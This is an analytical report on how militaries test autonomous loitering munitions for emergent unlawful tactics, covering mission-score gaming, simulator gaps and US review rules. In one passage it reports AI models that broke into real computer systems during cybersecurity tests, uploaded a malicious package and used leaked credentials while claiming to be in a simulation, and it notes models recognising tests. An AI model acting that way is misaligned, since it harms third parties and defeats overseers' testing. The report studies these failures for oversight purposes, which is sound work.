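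It would also stop the munitions from attacking most rocket launchers, because launchers have crews. The developers would have to change "person" to "civilian", and the guard would then depend on a classifier that distinguishes civilians from soldiers. The proof would still be correct, but it would cover only how the program uses the classifier's output. If the classifier misclassified a queueing motorist as a soldier, the guard would allow the dive, as specified.

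### Why the mission score approves the lorry tactic

Suppose one of these methods has worked and the testers have hundreds of recordings of munitions striking lorries at filling stations. Whether anyone objects depends on the pass criterion. The simplest criterion is a minimum mission score, such as two launches prevented per munition. An attack on a launcher prevents two launches and just passes, while an attack on a lorry prevents six, three times the required number.

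A better search makes this worse. When testers elicit more lorry strikes, the average score rises and the weapon looks more impressive, because the developers trained the munitions on the same score. A test that reuses the training objective can show that the training succeeded, but not that the objective was wrong.

Standard measures for AI models do not show whether a tactic is acceptable. The Department of Defense suggests accuracy, precision and recall, among others. Precision is the share of objects labelled as lorries that are lorries, and recall is the share of lorries that the system finds. The munitions could score 100 per cent on both and still strike a lorry in a crowd of motorists, because both measure only how well the system identifies lorries. The guidebook acknowledges that choosing metrics that reflect the desired performance can be complex and depends on context. It also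 advises developers to specify acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment. Doing so before the trials would help with the lorry tactic, because an officer who had already written "no strikes at filling stations in use" would be more likely to recognise the tactic as a problem.

### Why legal judgements resist metrics

Distinction is the easiest targeting rule to quantify, because a simulator records which of its vehicles are military and a program can count the mistakes. Proportionality is much harder, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on events outside the engagement. Destroying a fuel lorry, for example, may matter far more on the eve of an offensive than a week later.

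The rule also concerns the harm an attacker could expect beforehand, whereas a program that counts simulated deaths measures the harm that occurred. A strike on a busy station is disproportionate if the expected harm was excessive, even if the warhead fails and nobody dies. A proportionate strike may kill more people than anyone could have foreseen. Testers can reduce the role of luck by running the same strike many times and averaging the results. This gives them an estimate of the harm, but they still need a rule for how much is too much.

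They could invent a rule, such as one civilian death for every ten launches prevented. The rule would raise moral objections, and if the developers put it in the training score, the algorithm would tend to find tactics that go right up to the limit whenever doing so prevented more launches. A commander who weighs each case might stay far below it.

In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) observe that developers rarely build proportionality safeguards into military AI, and argue that doing so may not be technically possible. They see a risk that developers will optimise systems for technical performance instead of legal compliance. The munitions illustrate that risk well. A safeguard that only refers doubtful strikes to a lawyer would still be useful.

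Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, is more optimistic. He agrees that a simple accuracy score cannot test proportionality, and proposes sets of scenarios that show how a system chooses between options, including whether it consistently prefers the one that achieves the objective with the least harm and whether it advises against a strike when the harm would be excessive. He also wants specialised red teams to try to make AI systems break the law of armed conflict before fielding. Callahan has an interest in the idea because he works for Scale AI, which develops benchmarks of this kind, but it is sensible.

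He mainly has in mind systems that recommend options to a commander. A loitering munition doesn't make recommendations, but testers can infer its choices by comparing pairs of scenarios. In one, a lorry stays at a busy station. In the other, it drives off after ten minutes along an empty road. If the munitions strike at the station just as often in both, they aren't taking the safer opportunity when it exists. This is direct evidence about precautions in attack that a single recording couldn't provide, because it wouldn't show what would have happened if the munition had waited.

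Somebody still has to decide which strikes in the scenarios were excessive. If two experienced lawyers disagree about 30 strikes out of 200, no automatic criterion can match both lawyers' judgments on those 30. Reporting such cases separately is probably better than averaging the two opinions into a score.

### What a lawyer would need to see

A lawyer who spent five minutes on each of the 3,000 recordings from the earlier trials would need 250 hours. If a program first sorted them into 20 groups by target, waiting place and approach, the lawyer could watch ten from each group in about 17 hours. The biggest groups need at least as much attention as the unusual cases, since the lorry tactic would be one of the biggest. When grouped together, 600 strikes at filling stations also look like a policy of attacking filling stations rather than separate decisions about particular lorries.

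For each group, the lawyer would want to know how often the tactic occurs, who was near the target, what other targets the munitions passed up, and whether waiting would have reduced the danger. Replays should be laid over an aerial photograph of a real station, because seeing the shop, the pumps and the queue would lead the lawyer to ask questions that a point on a road would not. Testers should also list what the simulator leaves out, because a lawyer can't be expected to notice the absence of people it never included.

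Much of this information is available only if someone decides beforehand to record it. If a simulator logs only hits and launches prevented, a later reviewer cannot use those logs to find out how many people were standing nearby. Pump Court Chambers' *The lawyer belongs at the design table not the final gate*, a post by a barrister and former warfare officer, recommends that lawyers help design the trials to produce evidence of compliance. The barrister offers this as a paid service, but the point about missing records still holds.

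Information from inside the weapon could help too. The Department of Defense describes "cognitive instrumentation", tools built into a system to record its sensor readings and internal representations. It hopes these will help testers tell a coding error from a shortage of training data or a faulty sensor. For the munitions, such records might show that a parked lorry strongly affects the decision to dive while the number of people nearby has no effect. The department calls this an emerging solution, and the recorded numbers would need a lot of interpretation before a lawyer could use them.

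### Opaque models and partial data

Buchan doubts that close cooperation between lawyers and engineers will be enough, because nobody can fully explain a neural network's behaviour. His objection holds even if the replays are well organised. The lawyer can see from them what the munitions do at filling stations, but not whether they would do the same at a bus depot. Without an explanation, the only way to find out is to run more trials.

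Buchan also points out that developers may train these systems on incomplete, limited, synthetic or biased data, which makes them behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. If testers use the developers' simulator, the same flaws carry over into the trials and can prevent both testers from eliciting emergent strategies and reviewers from recognising them. A separate team with its own simulator would be more likely to notice the flaws, provided it didn't build that simulator from the same data.

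Buchan also lists enemy interference as a difficulty. An enemy may hack the system or make a protected object look like a target. He gives the example of a school bus altered so that the system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. A strike on that bus would result from deception, not an emergent strategy, but testers could look for both with the same trained adversary if they let it change how vehicles look.

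### Legal advisers inside defence companies

The missing motorists are easiest to notice while the developers are building the simulation, but government reviewers are not usually present then. Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. The advisers would comment on designs at the company's request, and review would run alongside development instead of starting at the end.

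The argument for starting reviews early is mainly about speed. Testing a machine-learning system can take longer than the company needs to produce the next version, so a review that begins when the weapon is ready will be out of date by the time it ends. If the review finds a defect, the company must also rework every version built on the faulty one. An adviser who asked early why filling stations had no people in them could save the munitions' developers most of their retraining.

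With the invented detection figures, such advisers would help more by suggesting new scenarios than by interpreting scripted tests. If they only helped reviewers interpret the tests, and raised recognition from 80 to 95 per cent, detection would rise from 20 to about 24 per cent. If they instead suggested enough new scenarios to double elicitation from 25 to 50 per cent, with recognition still at 80 per cent, detection would reach 40 per cent. A company that brings in its adviser only to read the final test report would therefore miss most of the benefit.

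Wood and Hamilton say their proposal is "no silver bullet" and do not intend it to add oversight. Companies decide whether to seek or follow the advice, which should make engineers more willing to ask awkward questions. But a company can also leave the adviser out of the meeting where it chooses the training score, or ignore the advice, and the companies that most need an adviser may be the least likely to consult one.

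An adviser who has spent two years helping to shape a weapon may find it hard to see its faults, so someone else should review it for the State. The official reviewer could ask for a record of the advisers' questions and the company's answers, which would show whether anyone had raised the issue of the motorists. Requesting this record would restore some of the oversight that Wood and Hamilton want to avoid, and engineers might ask fewer questions if they knew the reviewer would read it.

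## How far do simulation results hold on the battlefield?

Testers will run most of their scenarios in simulation. The results are useful only if the weapon behaves on the battlefield roughly as it did in the simulator. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behavior the sim-to-real gap. Its four main sources are physics, sensors, civilians and the enemy.

### Where a simulator can be wrong

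A simulated munition may turn more tightly than the real one, or lose less speed in a headwind. *BVR Sim* (2026), a paper about a simulator for air combat, shows how much such physical details can matter. In one experiment, a policy trained only on a simulated F-16 flew four other simulated aircraft, without further training, against an opponent that followed fixed rules. A separate controller translated the policy's decisions into flight commands. The policy won an average of 45.5 per cent of its fights when the controller was adjusted to each aircraft, but 13.2 per cent when the controller kept the F-16's settings. The experiment was run entirely in simulation, so it can't show how much the results would differ on a real aircraft.

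Simulated sensors are another source of error. A simulated camera may show a clear side view of a lorry where a real one would show glare, dust and a lorry half hidden by a filling station's canopy. The Department of Defense notes that matching simulated outputs to real sensor data requires balancing accuracy against cost and computing power. It also warns that software designed to run in real time may behave less realistically when a simulator speeds it up, which weakens the case for running trillions of scenarios.

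Civilians are hard to simulate because war changes what they do. A fuel shortage can lengthen the queue at a petrol station from three cars to eighty. Drivers who hear a munition overhead may run into the shop, hide under the canopy or drive off. A model built from peacetime traffic data would include none of this behaviour. The enemy is harder still to simulate because it chooses its behaviour after seeing what the weapon does.

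Errors about civilians and the enemy matter most when simulating engagement strategies. A strategy is a set of choices about what to attack, when and where, and its success and legality depend largely on where people are and what they do next. Testers can measure a munition's drag through repeated flights over a range, and the result will be much the same next year. But they can't sample how civilians behave in a war that hasn't started, and an enemy has good reason to abandon any pattern they record.

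Mistakes about civilians are also easier to overlook than mistakes about physics. If the simulated drag is too low, real munitions fall short, the mission score drops and someone investigates. But live trials won't reveal that the simulation left out the people at filling stations, because the test range is empty too.

### Tactics that exist only inside or only outside the simulator

Some strategies work only because of a flaw in the simulator, like the hide-and-seek agents' exploits of simulated physics. Suppose a simulator hides a launcher behind smoke but, because of a programming error, still draws its shadow. The loitering munitions learn to wait for smoke and dive at the shadows. On a real battlefield, the smoke hides the shadows too. A reviewer who relied on the simulation might approve the weapon for performance it can't achieve in the field, or reject it for an unlawful tactic that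 wouldn't work there. The simulation also wouldn't show what the munitions do when the tactic fails, which might be to dive at the nearest dark shape.

Other strategies appear only on the battlefield. Suppose the developers have added motorists to the simulated filling stations and retrained the munitions, which now avoid crowded forecourts. In the simulation, fuel lorries drive day and night. Once the munitions are in service, the enemy bans daytime deliveries, and drivers park in villages until dark. The learned policy still favours parked lorries and avoids crowds only at filling stations, so the munitions begin to gather over villages.

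In the simulation, no lorry ever parked in a village, so the reviewer could not have seen the problem in any recording. A learned policy produces some action for every input, so the munitions would still act on inputs unlike anything in the policy's training.

### How the United States accredits a simulation

The U.S. rules for using simulations in weapons testing involve three steps. Verification checks that the software computes what its designers intended. Validation checks that its results match the real world closely enough for a stated purpose. Accreditation is the official decision that testers may use the simulation for that purpose.

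The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out the process for simulations that replace required live data. It allows such simulations when real threats or targets are unavailable, or when scale, safety or other defensible constraints rule out a live test. The organisation responsible for the tests first writes an accreditation plan that sets how much uncertainty it will accept. The simulation's manager then lists the outputs to compare with live results, the conditions to vary, and the number of live and simulated trials needed.

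Testers collect the live data under conditions that match the simulated ones. They must not validate a simulation with the data used to build it, since a model can reproduce those data and still fail to predict anything else. Accreditation covers only the intended use and the range of conditions examined, and it must normally come before the runs that produce official results. Where live data are missing, testers can use expert review or comparison with a more detailed model, but according to the manual, the missing data may prevent accreditation altogether.

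A State that followed these demanding rules would avoid many bad simulations but could still miss the lorry tactic. The manual covers a weapon's effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality, but not its lawfulness. Testers could properly accredit a simulator for estimating launches prevented per munition, and a lawyer might then assume that its count of civilian deaths was equally reliable.

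The manual also requires the plan to describe any missing condition that could significantly influence the results. That should include the missing motorists, but it depends on which results the testers had in mind. Motorists don't affect the number of launches prevented, so a conscientious modeller measuring only that could leave them out of the plan. If a legal reviewer had asked for "civilians near each strike" as an output, the same rule would have required the plan to mention them.

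In the manual's terms, statistical uncertainty comes from chance and shrinks as testers add runs, while systematic uncertainty comes from a constant error in the model and isn't reduced by extra runs. The earlier bound of 0.1 per cent from 3,000 clean trials accounts only for chance. If the simulator has no lorries parked in villages, even three million runs won't test how the weapon responds to them.

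### Why validation can miss the tactic that training selects

Validation usually compares the simulation with reality in situations people have chosen, whereas training looks for whatever scores best in the simulation. Suppose the algorithm can choose among 1,000 tactics, each of which would actually prevent two launches per munition, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 launches. Testers who flew ten randomly chosen tactics would find typical errors of about 10 per cent and no consistent bias, and would probably validate the simulator.

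The algorithm, however, picks the tactic with the highest simulated score, which is the one whose score happens to have the largest upward error. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations, or 0.65 launches, so the chosen tactic seems to prevent about 2.65 launches, a third more than it really does. Decision analysts call this overestimate the optimiser's curse. The testers' sample of ten had only a 1 per cent chance of including that tactic.

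Once training is finished, testers can deal with this case by flying the tactics the munitions actually use. They can't test the village tactic this way, because the simulation never produced it. Even a perfect match between simulated and live attacks on launchers would be no evidence about villages.

### What domain randomisation adds

Domain randomisation is a training method as well as a way of generating tests. In training, the developers change the simulator slightly for each practice battle. A tactic that works only at one exact value of drag does badly in most battles, so training selects for tactics that work across the whole range. If the real value falls within that range, the real world is in effect one more variation.

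Varying the simulation works well against moderate errors in its physics and sensors, and it removes some tactics that depend on a precise flaw. It doesn't remove a flaw that all the variations share. For example, if the launcher's shadow shows through the smoke in every version, the munitions will still learn to dive at shadows.

Developers can randomise people too, for instance by placing between 0 and 80 motorists at each station and varying how fast they run. This would probably make the munitions better at avoiding queues. But a program can't vary the number of lorries in a village unless a developer has thought to include villages. The Department of Defense also warns that careless randomisation can bias the results. Random variation is also a poor substitute for an enemy, because an enemy will keep returning to whichever conditions the weapon handles worst.

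### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The best public evidence of learned tactics moving from a simulator to a military aircraft comes from the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. After the simulated AlphaDogfight contest, DARPA continued the work in its Air Combat Evolution programme. Four organisations flew different AI agents on the aircraft in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and said these were to be expected. Those first flights used simulated opponents and weapons, and a safety pilot was on board.

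Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. In September 2023, an AI agent flew against a human pilot in a real F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

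This result is encouraging for the simulation's physics, but it also shows why live flights are necessary, since even a well-studied aircraft behaved somewhat differently from its simulation. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it critical to fly the agents to check that difference, and said the team could update an agent and fly it again within hours. The changes averaged nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight, but the published figures don't separate corrections for the simulation's mistakes from new features and routine improvements. Because the software changed so much, the 21 flights also can't be counted as 21 trials of the same system.

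The flights provide less evidence about tactics. Officials declined to tell Defense News (*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024) how often the AI had beaten the human pilot. After a DARPA briefing, the Secretary of the Air Force said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, 2024), but it is unclear from this remark whether he meant the real flights.

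DefenseScoop also reports that the team trained and tested its agents to comply with combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. This was an advance on the simulated contest, where the winning agent had ignored the usual separation rule. But people had written those rules down beforehand. A dogfight over a test range also involves no civilians and only one opponent, who can adapt for only a few minutes at a time.

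### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot air-defence system shows how a weapon can fail when the battlefield differs from the conditions it was designed for. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one American and one British, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined both incidents. The system was following written rules when it mistook the aircraft for incoming missiles, so the failure was misidentification and not an emergent strategy.

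The designers had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks. It worked largely automatically, and the army trained its operators to trust the software. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, a ratio the board put at 4,000 friendly flights to each missile. This protocol made sense when most fast objects were hostile, but it was dangerous in Iraq because almost none were.

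The board estimated that Patriot, with about 60 fire units deployed, had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million opportunities, and two shoot-downs would be a rate of less than one in a million. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about three million trials without a friendly shoot-down to show in advance that the rate was below one in a million.

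The main fault was in the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft. The board found that this system had performed "very poorly" and that many live training exercises had already revealed the problem. It was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The board's public summary gives little detail on the formal test programme, so the case doesn't show that Patriot's simulations were inaccurate.

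### Waymo and the closed freeway

Waymo's driverless cars have a much longer real-world record than any autonomous weapon is likely to have before fielding. By September 2026 they had driven 271 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo estimates that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). An independent study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

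On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, California barred the company from its freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that Waymo had repeated incidents in work zones and that another car had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold vehicles back. Safety problems had now stopped Waymo's freeway rides in the state twice that year. The company then paused all its U.S. freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

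The average safety record can be excellent despite these incidents, because one uncommon situation that the cars handle badly hardly affects an average over 271 million miles. Cars that run the same software also tend to repeat an error, as three did in the same closure and as the munitions did.

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, concludes from self-driving cars that developers need real-world testing to find hidden failures. She warns that relying on simulation alone for AI weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights, and wants governments to pay for physical test ranges. The Waymo case supports her warning more strongly than her proposal for test ranges. The cars entered the closure on a public road during normal service, after years of real driving. A test range would have exposed the problem only if someone had built a suitable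 closure on it.

### Models that treated the world as a simulation

A fielded system can also go wrong by acting as though it were still in a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet.

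In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the surroundings were real, the model's actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief that the targets were part of the exercise. By September, it thought the models had tended to interpret the evidence in ways that let them continue.

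Anthropic had not predicted this from its pre-release tests, because none of them combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When the company later recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models behaved similarly in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what their results imply for the real world. This problem is hard to avoid, because testers can change almost every feature of a simulation but cannot make it real.

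Some current models can recognize signs that they are being tested. This could make trials misleading for a weapon that used a general-purpose language model to plan attacks, but probably not for munitions whose learned policy processes only sensor readings. Such a policy could still respond differently to real images than to cleaner simulated ones.

### Staged live trials

The obvious remedy is to test the weapon in increasingly realistic stages. The Department of Defense describes simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement for it. For the munitions, testers could start by running the actual flight software in the simulator. They could then fly a real munition over an empty airfield while a computer feeds it simulated lorries and motorists, and later use real vehicles and mannequins on a range. Before each flight, they would record the simulator's prediction, then compare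 it with what happened.

A few flights can show that a simulator is wrong. Suppose it predicts that the munitions will dive at a lorry with people beside it in 2 per cent of approaches, and they do so in 8 of 40 live approaches. If the prediction were correct, the chance of 8 or more dives would be about one in a million. The same 40 flights are much less useful for showing that the simulator is right, because even if the munitions never dived, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

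Live trials are expensive. The X-62A programme needed a specially modified fighter, which made 21 flights in about ten months. Munitions are cheaper and testers can fly more of them, but each trial still needs a range, closed airspace and staff. Smaller substitute aircraft reduce the cost, though the department warns that tests with them may not reveal interactions that occur only in the complete system.

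The trials are also dangerous, because a diving munition could kill someone even without a warhead, and it has no room for a safety pilot. The department's alternative is runtime assurance, which relies on a guard program like the one that blocks dives near civilians. Testers could set it to cancel every dive at the last moment and record the dive as an attack. This would let them try riskier situations, but only if they trusted the program enough to put people underneath, and they probably shouldn't trust it that much.

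Mannequins don't panic or join a queue, so these trials still leave out much of what civilians do. Testers could capture more realistic behaviour by flying munitions over ordinary roads in their own country, with the warheads removed and the dive command disconnected, and logging every lorry the munitions would have attacked. Self-driving car developers use a similar method, in which the software makes decisions while a human drives. A week of such flights would almost certainly have exposed the original lorry tactic, because real filling stations have people in them, whom a modeller can forget to include in a simulation. The flights would need aviation safety approval and would show only peacetime behaviour.

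The best substitute for a real enemy is probably an exercise in which an opposing unit can hide its launchers however it likes, sees the results of each attack, and gets credit for making the weapon perform badly. Soldiers with two weeks and that incentive might well think of parking fuel lorries in a village. A real enemy would have months, and would also be willing to use inhabited villages.

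## What testing and repeat review do armed forces require now?

Armed forces could run most of the trials described so far, but each State's own rules largely determine whether they have to. The United States was the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The latest version that appears to be public is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It does not cover mines, unarmed drones or cyber capabilities.

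### What the American directive demands

The directive requires "rigorous" hardware and software checks, "realistic" trials, and training and tactics for the people who will use the weapon. Together, these must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic surroundings against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask the operator. It must be robust enough to minimise failures.

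The directive does not quantify "sufficient confidence". An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none. Under its glossary, unintended engagements need only fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". One official might accept the 3,000 clean trials of the retrained munitions, which put the rate of unlawful attacks at no more than 0.1 per cent, and another might not, though both would have followed the directive.

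The words "as anticipated" matter more for emergent strategies, but a tester can report a departure from expectations only if someone has written the expectations down in enough detail. If the test plan expects only that the munitions will prevent rocket launches, munitions that do so by using the lorry tactic function as anticipated, even though nobody anticipated the tactic.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set a higher standard on paper than the 2023 version, because it stated that testing and training "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. No finite number of trials can ensure that, so the 2023 wording is more honest, but it also gives officials more room to accept weak evidence. The change is incomplete, since the 2023 section on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" the same result.

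| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | They "will ensure" that the weapon functions as anticipated | They provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Unanticipated emergent behaviour | Testers analyse behaviour that results from complex operational environments | Testers analyse such behaviour, with no cause stated |
| New operating states after a software change | Testers must examine each one | Testers examine each one as the operational test office directs |
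| Changes that need new senior approval | No list | Substantial changes in algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures |
| Waiver in urgent cases | Cannot cover the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |

### What the approving officials check

The first of the two senior approvals comes before formal development. Officials verify that the weapon's design and intended use account for "risks to non-targets", and the directive gives the weapon's target-selection logic as an example of what to consider. This check is the most likely to expose the lorry tactic, but the learned policy may not exist yet when it takes place.

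For the second approval, officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that commanders can use it in accordance with the law of war, and that the legal review is complete. These requirements do not repeat the question about bystanders, though officials could raise it themselves under any of them.

The loitering munitions would need both approvals. Their operator chooses types of target, and under the directive a type of target is not a "specific target group", so the munitions count as autonomous. Four categories are exempt from senior approval:

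- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that defend bases, or craft with people aboard, against incoming attacks
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks, against equipment

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons leaves a gap in senior review. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator picks the individual target and the weapon decides when to fire. For example, an operator might select a particular fuel lorry, and the munition might have learned to wait until the lorry parks among other vehicles. That is an emergent engagement strategy because it concerns the timing of an attack, yet the senior officials would not review the weapon. The directive's testing rules would still apply.

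Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 text for still allowing senior approval to be waived in urgent cases. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, and a separate paragraph still requires a legal review, although the waiver clause no longer lists that review as an exception. But when approval is waived, three senior officials no longer have to look at the evidence.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the approvals work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to share anything about specific weapons in the approval process.

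### Does any clause require a search for unexpected tactics?

The closest requirement is that testing include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". On a narrow reading, testers comply if they analyse any unexpected behaviour that appears in the trials they had already planned. On a broader reading, they must search for such behaviour, because they can't analyse what no trial has elicited, and planned trials are unlikely to target behaviour nobody anticipated.

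The broader reading makes better sense of the phrase, and the 2023 edit slightly strengthens it. The 2012 clause covered emergent behaviour "resulting from the effects of complex operational environments". Until the 2023 edit, a developer could have argued that the lorry tactic fell outside this clause because it resulted from the training score.

The clause does not prescribe a method, a number of trials or a separate team, so a programme could satisfy it with a months-long adversarial search or with two paragraphs in a test report. It also does not require testers to send the analysis to the legal reviewer, and the analysis is not among the items that senior officials verify before fielding.

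Another provision covers behaviours that testing misses. Before fielding, trials must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviours "observed or discovered during future system operations". This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if someone recognises the behaviour in service. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use. Such monitoring would not detect the lorry tactic, because the munitions would strike at filling stations from their first day in service and so would not depart from an established pattern.

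### The revision due in September 2026

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update had not appeared by the week of the deadline, when the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* urged the Pentagon to use the update to secure human control. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without releasing it.

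The memorandum gives the drafters instructions that may conflict. The White House wants agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also wants rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standardised test methods within 120 days, and it wants an AI test range if Congress funds one. The revision could make an unexpected strategy easier or harder to find, depending on which tests the drafters consider unnecessary.

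Its definitions also don't cover how a weapon achieves its results. "Reliability" means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and "robustness" means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. Robustness is demanding, since it would take testers beyond the conditions that the weapon's designers had in mind. But the lorry-hunting munitions could meet both definitions, because they prevent launches dependably and would probably go on doing so in bad weather.

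A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what safeguards would accompany any revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing. One of the six questions in Gallego (2026) is whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm during development, testing and fielding. Such staff would be well placed to notice that a simulation included no motorists. Gallego also warns that foreign adversaries could deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. For example, an enemy that knew the munitions favoured parked lorries could park one beside a school to draw a strike there.

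Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published before that date, reports that he had not yet heard back. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That description is generous, because the directive defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further human intervention and sets out how officials may approve them. Michael Horowitz, whose job at the Pentagon in 2022 was to update the directive, was less worried than Gallego about the revision because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. He is probably right about the military's incentives, but a reliable weapon can still use an unlawful tactic.

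Part of the debate is about what the directive should cover. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the directive's definitions without replacing them. CSIS wants the term "autonomous weapon system" to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This wider definition would matter for emergent strategies. Suppose a trained program assigns targets to hundreds of simple munitions and learns to send them to filling stations. A reviewer who examined only the munitions would find nothing wrong, because each one flies where the program sends it.

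### The Senate's proposals and the test office

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would put the directive's review process and criteria for testing into law, so a future defence secretary could not remove them by changing department policy. The draft would also require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their target selection. For a learned policy, the "logic" is a large set of numerical weights, but a record of what each munition detected, attacked and did not attack would be useful to a lawyer.

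The committee also proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could reveal a tactic before it killed anyone. A single strike on a lorry at a deserted filling station looks like a success, but forty such reports from different units would show a pattern. But the units would have to recognise each strike as unintended, and they may not if the lorry was a legitimate target. According to NOTUS, the bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in June.

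The draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees operational testing across the armed services, responsible for ensuring that weapons function as anticipated. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered that office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The military services still run the trials, as the directive requires, but the cuts leave fewer people outside the services who can ask why a trial left something out.

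The directive relies on this office more than the 2012 version did. The director approves operational test plans for major programmes, sets standards for collecting data after fielding, and decides how far testers must examine a weapon's new operating states after a change. With half the staff, the office will have to choose which programmes to examine closely, and cheap munitions may not be among them.

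The Pentagon wants to field autonomous weapons faster. A new command for autonomous warfare is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, with a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed weapons (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In November, Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of those weapons probably fall under the directive's exemption for supervised defences, so the ordinary approvals may be the only ones they go through.

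### The United Kingdom and Australia

Both countries are parties to Additional Protocol I, so the legal review is a treaty duty that no minister can waive. Their policies on autonomy are less specific than the American one about who must sign what. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, the British standard is "appropriate human oversight", from Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Wider British policy uses the term "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context.

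These standards concern the people around the weapon, and an unexpected tactic can defeat them even when everyone follows the rules. An officer supervising the munitions on a screen sees a lorry, a valid target type and a strike. To intervene, the officer must notice the forecourt in the few seconds before impact. Oversight works much better if the officer already knows from testing what to watch for.

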